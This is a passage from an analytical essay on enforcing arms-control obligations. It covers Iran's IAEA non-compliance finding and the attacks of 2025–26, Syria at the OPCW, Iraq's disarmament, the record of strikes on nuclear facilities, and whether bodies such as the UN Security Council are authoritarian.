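Snapback therefore worked as intended but still left a large gap. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, but each government now decides how far to enforce them. A designer who copies the clause should give the monitors the same protection, for instance by appointing them in advance and letting them work until a majority votes to stop them. Findlay describes broader proposals for the Security Council to commit in advance to an automatic response whenever a state breaks its obligations. Governments have so far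 rejected them. Snapback was easier to accept because everyone knew which state it was for, and because Iran agreed to it in exchange for sanctions relief.

### The finding of 2025 and the referral of 2026

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, in paragraph 3 of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted on 10 June 2026, only recalls that finding. Of two accounts of the latest referral, the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the correct date, but the Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites.

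The finding came a day before the first attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, so it concerned a much older dispute than the one over access to the damage. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and since 2019 Iran had given no explanation they thought technically credible. The Agency concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It believed Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018, and did not know where those items had gone. Iran insisted it had declared everything.

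According to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 Board members voted for the finding, three voted against and 11 abstained. The same resolution put off the referral. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, yet the Board deferred the referral again in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. The governments that sponsored the resolution accept that reporting is compulsory. In the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), they say the Board waited to give Iran time to choose a different path.

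Governments had a sensible reason to wait, because a threat is much less useful once it has been carried out. But while the Board took a little over four months to go from finding to referral in 2005–06, it took almost fifteen in 2025–26. During the second delay, inspectors lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA normally aims to detect the removal of such material within a month.

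The Security Council met on 27 October, after the Board finally voted for the referral despite opposition from Russia, China and Niger. Russia and China voted against the discussion, but procedural votes can't be vetoed, and 11 members approved the agenda, as News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports. Rafael Grossi told the Council that his inspectors had been available to return for months. Iran's ambassador accused the Council of a double standard in which "the aggressor is shielded with impunity", according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

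Iran had said it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In a report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA suggested that Iran begin with "incremental steps". Six days later Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, and Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

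Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). That may be too harsh, since the referral put the evidence before every UN member and may help governments justify their own sanctions. But it posed little new threat to Iran, because UN sanctions had returned a year earlier and the country was also under attack and a naval blockade.

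### Syria at the OPCW

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the Security Council resolved to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its commitments. A joint UN-OPCW team later concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon in 2014 and 2015. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over those attacks. That autumn the team blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the extension of the team's mandate.

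The OPCW's members then did what they could without the Security Council. In June 2018 they voted, over Russian objections, to let the secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then it could say only whether an attack had taken place. In the report of April 2020, its new team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites behind those attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation.

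By the time Syria was suspended, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, Assad's forces had retaken much of the territory where they had used gas. Losing the right to vote in The Hague did him almost no harm. But the suspension left Syria's obligations in place, so inspectors kept their legal right to ask questions, and the government that replaced Assad had a clear list of steps for regaining the vote. The investigators' findings may have mattered more than the penalty, because prosecutors and governments could use them elsewhere.

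A powerful member is even harder to punish. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and it imposed sanctions. Wasil noted that November that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Members had already failed to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council in 2023, a kind of penalty that requires neither a finding nor the Security Council.

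### How likely punishment has to be

The earlier deterrence calculation, *p* × *L* > *G*, used a single probability for detection and punishment together. These cases suggest separating them. Let *p* now be only the chance that inspectors detect a violation, and *q* the chance that anyone then punishes it. *G* is still the gain from cheating and *L* the loss. Suppose that punishment takes away the gain, for instance by forcing the state to dismantle what it built.

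A government that cheats is punished with probability *pq*, and then loses *L*. Otherwise it keeps *G*. Cheating has a negative expected value when

(1 − *pq*) × *G* < *pq* × *L*

and dividing both sides by *pq* × *G* gives the condition for deterrence:

*L*/*G* > (1 − *pq*)/(*pq*)

The table shows how many times larger than the gain the loss has to be.

| Chance of detection (*p*) | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
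|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

If inspectors detect nine violations in ten but governments punish only one in five of those, the loss from punishment has to exceed about 4.6 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Perfect detection would lower that only to 4 times. If inspectors still detected nine in ten but governments punished four in five of those, a loss of about 0.4 times the gain would be enough. A body that already detects most cheating therefore gains much more from reliable punishment than from better detection.

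A value of 0.2 for *q* is plausible. Excluding Libya, new UN sanctions have followed one of the six IAEA referrals within a year, though the latest case is still open and six cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Counting national sanctions would raise the figure.

The model leaves out a good deal. Punishment often fails to take away the gain, as in North Korea, which kept its bombs. The loss then has to exceed 1/(*pq*) times the gain, or about 5.6 times with the first set of figures. Penalties also come late, and a leader who expects to be out of office or dead by then will discount them. Harsher penalties are less likely to be imposed, because sanctions that hurt the target usually hurt the countries that impose them. And governments respond to what they believe about *p* and *q*, which may be far from the true values.

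Another assumption in the model is that an honest government never suffers the loss. Suppose instead that it has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, a state that cheats has an 18 per cent chance of being punished, only 8 points higher, so the loss has to exceed 0.82/0.08, or about 10 times the gain, to deter cheating. If honest and dishonest states were equally likely to suffer the loss, no penalty would deter anyone. Iran could reasonably have concluded in 2018 that honesty gave it no protection, because the United States reimposed sanctions while Iran was keeping to the deal. Snapback made the return of UN sanctions almost certain if any party demanded it, but by 2025 Iran was already bearing most of the loss that sanctions could inflict.

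### Sanctions that never have to happen

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions against nuclear programmes are more effective than their poor record against sanctioned states suggests. A government that depends heavily on the United States for trade and protection will expect sanctions to hurt, so it will not start a weapons programme. The governments that start one anyway are mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, and they are also the least likely to give in.

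Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. The other four go ahead and face sanctions, and one of those gives up. A researcher who counted only the cases where sanctions were imposed would find a success rate of one in four, although the threat and the sanctions together had stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

Miller tested the idea with data on countries from 1950 to 2000. In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions much more believable. He found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes after that. Sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, where American threats worked because both governments had so much to lose.

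Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, and that protection may be why they do not want a bomb. Miller's comparison of the periods before and after the laws helps, because many of these countries had American protection in both. But the laws were not the only change in the 1970s, when the NPT was also gaining members and the main exporters were tightening their controls. His results make it plausible that threats deter, but they do not show how much of the decline in new programmes threats caused.

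The coercion in his study was also American, not international. Congress decided on it, and other countries, including those under threat, had no vote or veto. It relied on countries' dependence on the US economy, so it had least effect on isolated governments such as North Korea's, which were also among the most determined to build a bomb.

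## Using military force when penalties fail

Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear weapon. When penalties fail, other governments must either accept the weapon or use force, and they often disagree about who has the right to decide.

The UN Charter bans states from using force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it under Chapter VII. Force that the Council authorises is centralised coercion, because one body has decided on behalf of all UN members. The Council has no army. The Charter's drafters expected governments to sign agreements putting troops at its disposal, but none did, so the Council gives permission and willing states do the fighting. A government that bombs a reactor on its own judgement is using coercion that is not centralised, even if it claims to be upholding a treaty that nearly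 every state has signed.

The Council has never authorised an attack solely to stop a weapons programme. It came closest with Iraq, when it authorised a war for another reason and then used Iraq's defeat to disarm it.

### Disarming Iraq after the Gulf War

In November 1990 the Council allowed states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and an American-led coalition did so early the next year. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range over 150 km. An embargo on Iraqi oil would stay in place until Iraq complied.

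UNSCOM, the new UN inspectorate, had powers that no ordinary treaty gives. Its inspectors could enter any place without notice, question officials, take away documents, fly their own helicopters over Iraq and destroy the banned weapons they found. The United States lent them a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM's first head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, reported directly to the Security Council, so no board of member states could delay a complaint.

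The inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. They accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. In 1996 they demolished Al-Hakam, a factory that had made anthrax and botulinum toxin while Iraq claimed it made animal feed. The IAEA had removed the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium by early 1994. Bombing had achieved much less, mainly because the pilots did not know where to aim. American planners began the 1991 war with two nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors later found more than 20 nuclear sites.

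Inspectors in Iraq often needed outside pressure to enter sites or to leave with what they had found. In September 1991 a team discovered papers on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards kept its 44 members in a car park for four days because the team refused to give the papers back. The Security Council backed the inspectors, who left with copies. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry for about three weeks, and the team that eventually went in found nothing. In January 1993, after Iraq had barred UN flights and sent men into the demilitarised border zone, American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi air defences. American missiles then hit a factory linked to the nuclear programme, and Iraq let the flights resume. The Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences", but the three governments decided when to act on that warning, without a Council vote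 on the attacks.

Such threats worked less well later in the decade, partly because Iraq no longer expected to gain by giving in. Resolution 687 provided for ending the oil embargo once Iraq disarmed, but in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that disarming would be enough.

UNSCOM also depended on other governments for most of its staff and much of its equipment. It needed help from intelligence services because Iraq was using its own to hide things from the inspectors. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US agencies had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling the UN. By then the inspectors had left Iraq. In December 1998 Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, had reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain had bombed the country for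 four days. Many of the targets housed Saddam Hussein's guards and intelligence services. Critics suspected that information from inspections had helped to locate them, and this suspicion damaged the next inspectorate's chances before it was even set up.

### UNMOVIC and the invasion of 2003

The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Its inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, and its head, Hans Blix, would accept intelligence from states but not give them any in return. Iraq refused to admit them for three years. In November 2002, as American troops gathered in the Gulf, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq let the inspectors in within three weeks.

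The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, including Saddam's palaces, in less than four months. They found no stocks of banned weapons apart from a few old, mostly empty chemical munitions. They also found that a new Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly somewhat further than the 150 km limit, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. Blix told the Council in March 2003 that the remaining work would take months.

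The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a further resolution to clear the way for war, but dropped it when they could not get the nine votes it needed and France had promised a veto. The invasion began on 20 March 2003. In Resolution 1441, the Council had threatened "serious consequences" without settling who would judge whether Iraq had complied. The American and British governments argued that Iraq had broken the ceasefire, which revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. Many other governments replied that only the Council could decide that, and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the war illegal the following year. The war was therefore coercion by a group of states, though they cited Council resolutions to justify it.

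More than a thousand people searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion and found only leftovers from before 1991. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had not declared to UNSCOM. With few records and no inspectors as witnesses, it could never prove what had happened to all of them. Inspectors can't prove that a country has no hidden weapons, even if every warehouse they visit is empty, so the governments that received UNMOVIC's reports had to decide how much doubt they could accept. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years after the invasion.

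Coercive disarmament worked in Iraq, and the 2003 war added nothing to it. Supporters of the war can fairly answer that Blix's inspectors got in only because an army was waiting next door, and that the United States could not have kept it there for years. But that is a reason to find a form of pressure that is easier to sustain, rather than to invade. The circumstances were also unusual, because Iraq had just lost a war, it depended on selling oil by routes that others could block, and in 1991 no permanent member of the Security Council wanted to protect it. Even so, the embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade, while the people who had ordered the weapons stayed in power.

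### Do strikes on nuclear facilities work?

Governments that do not want to invade a country may still bomb its nuclear plants. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at the Tuwaitha centre. Israel called the attack self-defence. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, it argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because destroying it later might have caused a meltdown. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously.

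In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used several new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack had mixed effects on Iraq's plans. Iraq had no secret weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it. The attack also forced Iraqi scientists to switch to uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult. They wasted a great deal of money and effort, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

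Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq trying. Still, nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. He had been at war with Iran since 1980 and had other reasons to want a bomb. Defenders of the attack can also point out that the delay lasted until 1991, when the Gulf War ended the programme.

An invented example shows why supporters and critics of preventive strikes can both cite Osirak as evidence. Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb, which would take it four years. A strike adds five years to the work but raises the chance of that decision to 70 per cent. After five years, the probability that the government has a bomb is 30 per cent without the strike and zero with it. After ten years, it is 30 per cent without the strike and 70 per cent with it. The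 example suggests that a strike makes most sense when the attacker has a plan for using the time it gains.

One case can't show how often this happens, so Kreps and Fuhrmann examined the whole record in *Attacking the Atom*. They explain on the political science site Good Authority that they began in 2007, after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, and collected every strike on nuclear facilities since 1941, including Allied raids on German plants during the Second World War. They counted an attack only if a state meant it to delay another's acquisition of nuclear bombs. For each one, they asked how the programme would probably have developed without the attack.

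A study of past strikes on nuclear facilities found that they were more useful than sceptics believe but less effective than supporters claim. Peacetime attacks seem to have modestly delayed some programmes. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombers often missed or did not know where the important plants were. Many of the conditions behind past successes no longer hold, according to the study. Osirak was a single above-ground building that Iraq had bought from abroad, whereas a government that makes its own centrifuges can put them in a tunnel and build more.

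Their method was the best available, but it relies on guesses about events that never happened, and in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts only a little more than a dozen occasions on which states had targeted nuclear facilities. Governments also choose whom to attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a related study by Fuhrmann and Kreps of the years 1941 to 2000, includes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. Fear of retaliation or foreign criticism did not seem to deter attackers. They were more likely to strike if they thought the other government might use a bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. If those governments are also the most determined to rebuild, the record makes strikes look less effective than they would be against a less determined government.

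Syria is the best case for supporters of military force. It is not known to have tried to replace the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and seven years later the jihadist group Islamic State overran the area where the reactor had stood. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and could not easily have started again. According to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an attack may halt a programme for a time, but a state with advanced skills may respond by working harder and moving underground, while the attacker wrongly feels safe.

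### The attacks on Iran

Iran had those advanced skills by 2025. Israel attacked it from 13 to 24 June that year, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear facilities on 22 June. Both said they were acting in self-defence, without the Security Council's permission. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the uranium enrichment plants at the centre of Iran's nuclear programme.

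Inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and the IAEA withdrew them all by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. On 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo that set procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the damaged ones. But Iran took no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and the UN sanctions returned later that month. On 20 November the Board asked for details of Iran's uranium stock, and Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was over.

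The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva in February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

The new war reached nuclear sites, though news reports differ on this and many mention only the bombing of 2025. In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA stated that the attacks included the sites of some nuclear facilities. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz, and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that produced heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran reported attacks on the site of the Bushehr power station on four dates, and the Agency could see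 damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds a uranium ore processing plant at Ardakan and a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, both from a second Agency report. The news reports probably differ because the raids of 2025 had already wrecked the main enrichment plants, and because the heavy water plant does not count as a "nuclear facility" under safeguards rules.

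A settlement seemed close that summer. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, according to the Agency's report of 13 November (published in Persian by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*). Under a final agreement, Iran's enriched uranium might have been diluted inside the country with the Agency supervising. Three weeks later President Trump declared the memorandum finished. By 20 July Iran was accusing the United States of bombing the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026).

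### Sixteen bombs' worth of uranium

The IAEA estimated Iran's stock on the day of the first attack, largely from measurements its inspectors had made. The table converts the part stored as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, into significant quantities. Each batch was enriched "up to" the level shown, so the figures in the last two columns are upper limits.

| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
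|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The 60 per cent material matters most. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on, so uranium at that level has already had more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer. A fairly small hidden plant could do the rest. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to this level.

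According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the Agency and Western governments believe that most of this uranium survived the 2025 attacks. Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic in early 2026. Nobody outside Iran knows how much is still there, because the inspectors' continuous record of the material ended in June 2025.

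Inspectors also know little about the centrifuges that could enrich Iran's uranium further. Iran has kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started (dates from Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*). Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Iran says the plant was also attacked, but has not said whether it held any uranium.

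In its November report, the Agency said it was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. It did not accuse Iran of moving any to a weapons programme.

### Two accounts of the missing inspections

The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran. In a joint statement to the Board on 19 November, summarised by Israel National News, they argued that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement on its own, and that other states would start choosing which obligations to keep if Iran faced no consequences. They added that Grossi had repeatedly confirmed there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return.

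Iran, Russia and China had told the Board the day before that attacks and threats had made normal inspection impossible. They said full inspections could resume only after the fighting and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against another attack. Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that the Iranian ambassador, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. Iran's atomic energy chief had said in August that inspectors could not visit damaged plants until a procedure for wartime conditions was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

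Iran also fears that the information it gives inspectors will help someone target another attack. Its mission in Vienna complained that it had received no assurance against this. In 2025 Iranian officials accused the Agency of aiding the attacks, which Grossi told reporters he "vigorously" rejected, according to The National (2025). No public evidence supports that accusation, and Israel and the United States had intelligence of their own. But the general fear is reasonable, both because of UNSCOM's history in Iraq and because the Agency has to know exactly where the uranium is, which an attacker would also need to know. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, wants the Agency to tell its member states, which include the United States, more about where the uranium may be.

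Each account explains part of Iran's conduct. A bombed tunnel in a war zone is dangerous to work in, and the threats have continued. The safety argument is much weaker for places nobody had bombed. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the 2025 attacks, yet since February 2026 inspectors have been able to work only at Bushehr. Iran refused planned visits to the Tehran Research Reactor and a laboratory in the same city. It could also have sent the overdue reports without letting anyone in, although a truthful report would disclose where the uranium was. The Western governments are right that the safeguards agreement has no clause allowing Iran to suspend it. But one of those governments helped bomb the sites it now wants inspected, which makes their case less persuasive to other states.

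Grossi has proposed returning to the Cairo procedures and restoring access in stages. That would suit a government that mainly fears for its safety, and refusing even the smallest steps would make concealment look more likely. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands.

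### Destroyed plants and lost knowledge

The attacks destroyed a great deal. Before June 2025, Iran was adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month. In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Yet much of what remains is hard to bomb. Iran has been digging into Pickaxe, a mountain near Natanz, since suspected Israeli sabotage damaged an above-ground workshop in 2020. An analysis by CSIS, an American research institute, found that even the largest American bunker-busting bomb might not reach the halls inside, according to Iran International. Bombers could bury the entrances, but that would only delay the work.

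To weigh this against the loss of inspectors, it helps to think about warning time, which is how long other governments have between noticing a dash for a bomb and its completion:

warning time = time needed to build the bomb − time before anyone notices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the attacks Iran needed six months to build a bomb, and inspectors would have noticed missing uranium after one. Other governments would have had five months to respond. If bombing has stretched the work to 18 months, but spies and satellites would take 15 months to detect it, those governments would have only three months. If detection took six months, they would have twelve. Whether bombing gives them more time to respond depends almost entirely on how good the spying is.

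Israel has shown that its spies know Iran very well, so the more hopeful figure may be closer to the truth. But American intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, and in 2003 it was sure of weapons that did not exist. Without inspectors, governments may overlook a real programme or go to war over one that does not exist. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* noted in June 2026 that three months of war had hardly altered the Agency's assessment. The bombing may have achieved little, but without access the Agency would have written much the same report even if all the uranium had been destroyed.

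Keeping the inspectors would not necessarily have prevented the war. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the Agency's main findings about Iran when the bombing began. It was unclear whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about this, and inspectors can measure uranium much more easily than they can determine intentions. Brundage favours a similar inspectorate for AI but expects it to face the same difficulty, perhaps with much less time to act. Inspectors in Iraq also reported accurately in 2003, but their reports did not stop the invasion. Inspectors can give a government better grounds for deciding whether to use force, but they have no power over what it decides.

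## Judging whether a body is authoritarian

No court can overturn a decision of the UN Security Council to impose sanctions or permit a war. The IAEA can do far less to a state, and a government it accuses can respond at every stage. Critics often make the same complaints about both bodies, so a test that separates them is useful.

Authoritarian design, as defined at the start, is power that those subject to it cannot contest, have reviewed or take away. Six questions make that easier to check:

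1. Did those whom the body binds consent?
2. Can they leave?
3. Does law limit what the body may do?
4. Can anyone independent review its decisions?
5. Can members remove its officials?
6. Do its rules apply equally?

The fourth and fifth questions are closest to the definition. A bad answer to any of the questions matters more if the body can impose a heavy loss. The second question is awkward for a weapons treaty because the right to leave protects members from abuse. That right also allowed North Korea to withdraw and keep its plutonium. A body that makes leaving difficult owes its members better review in return.

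| Question | IAEA | OPCW | BWC | WHO | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent? | Yes, by joining and by signing a safeguards agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes, but new health rules bind members that don't opt out in time | To the UN Charter, not to each decision |
| Exit? | Yes; leaving the NPT takes three months | Yes, with 90 days' notice | Yes, with three months' notice | Yes, in practice | The Charter has no exit clause |
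| Limits in law? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though staff went beyond them in 2003 | Loose: the Council decides what threatens peace |
| Review? | Arbitration for some disputes | By other members; by a court only if both sides agree | Little to review | The affected state can speak but not appeal | No court can annul a decision |
| Removal? | Four-year terms; no set dismissal procedure | The same, with at most two terms | Only a small support unit | Five-year terms, at most two | Elected members rotate; permanent ones stay |
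| Equal rules? | No: five nuclear powers choose what inspectors see | Yes, apart from seats reserved for large industries | Yes, but five states can veto an investigation | Yes | No: five states can veto action against themselves |

The IAEA is weakest on outside review of its decisions. Its standard safeguards agreement lets a state take most disputes to arbitration, but excludes the finding a government would most want to contest, which is a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

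The Security Council does worst of the five bodies, and it is the only one that can order a large loss. Its main restraint is disagreement among its members. The veto protects the five permanent members and any country they choose to shield. A small country without that protection has to rely on seven of the elected members withholding their votes.

The table treats states as the parties bound by these treaties. Individuals never signed them, and a person whose bank account is frozen by a government cannot withdraw from them by giving three months' notice.

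### A treaty with two classes of member

The NPT fails the test of equal rules. Its terms let five members keep nuclear weapons, and no other member can join that group. Inspection is unequal too. Members without nuclear weapons must put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, while each of the five offers a list of plants and the IAEA inspects a few of them.

Defenders of the treaty can reasonably argue that governments consented to its inequality. Governments knew about the two classes of member when they signed, and most gave up little by joining. They also accepted the inequality as temporary, because the treaty commits its five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament.

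Nobody can hold the five permanent members of the Security Council to their treaty commitment to pursue nuclear disarmament. No inspectorate checks their progress, and each of them could veto a Security Council resolution about it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judges split eight to eight in the British case. The president's casting vote ended it in 2016 on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute before the case began, so the court never considered whether Britain had done enough to disarm.

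The treaty is unfair, but members can leave it, which is a strong reason not to call it authoritarian. Some reformers want to make leaving harder because they fear another North Korea. If they succeeded without giving members a way to enforce the promise of disarmament, it would be much harder to argue that the treaty's design is not authoritarian.

### Fifteen governments make law for the rest

On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 without a public debate. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' money, tighten its borders and share intelligence. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) explains why this was new. The Council had previously acted more like a police force, dealing with one war or one government at a time,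 but this resolution set general rules for every state with no end date, as a legislature does. Parts of the text came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of states had joined, so governments that had chosen to stay out of the treaty had to follow those rules anyway.

Hardly anyone objected. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" asked Andrés Franco, a diplomat from Colombia, which had a seat on the Council.

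The Council legislated again in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. This time other governments could speak in open debates, and some complained that fifteen states had no right to make law for the rest. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of his book in E-International Relations, describes how these objectors lost. Supporters of the resolution dismissed worries about the UN Charter as "legal niceties".

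Whether states consented depends on what they agreed to when they joined the UN. The Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions, and the permanent members maintain that this covers both resolutions. Several international lawyers reply that states agreed to let the Council deal with particular threats, and that it has since taken a power nobody gave it. The lawyers are probably closer to what governments expected in 1945, although the Charter's wording is loose enough to make the permanent members' reading arguable. Either way, the consent is weak, because a state can't withdraw it over a single decision.

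Resolution 1373 burdened some states more than others. The United States had drafted most of it from its own laws and had to change almost nothing. Kreuder-Sonnen writes that the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new duties against their domestic opponents. This was easy because the resolution did not define terrorism. Resolution 1540 raises the same problem of consent but seems to have done less harm. Its subject is narrower, and its oversight committee mostly collects reports and connects states with others that can help.

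### People on a list

The Council also began to punish individuals. Resolution 1267 of 1999 imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and later resolutions extended them to anyone associated with al-Qaida, anywhere. A government proposed a name to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, and if none of them objected within a few days, the name went on the sanctions list. Every state then had to freeze that person's assets and bar them from travelling. The person had no hearing and often never learned what the evidence was. All fifteen members had to agree to remove a name.

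Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, went to Sudan in 2003 to see his sick mother. The Sudanese authorities detained him twice, and the committee listed him in July 2006, days after his second release. Canada would not give him the papers to fly home, and he spent more than a year living in its embassy in Khartoum. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared his situation to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial* and ordered the government to bring him back. He stayed on the list until 2011.

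Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with property in Europe, had gone on the list in October 2001. He sued the European Union, which had frozen his assets to comply. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled for him. It reviewed only the EU regulation that carried out the sanctions, claiming no power over the Security Council, and found that the regulation violated his right to be heard and his right to property. The court gave the EU three months to fix the violations. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons against him and kept his assets frozen, so he sued again and won, with the final ruling in 2013.

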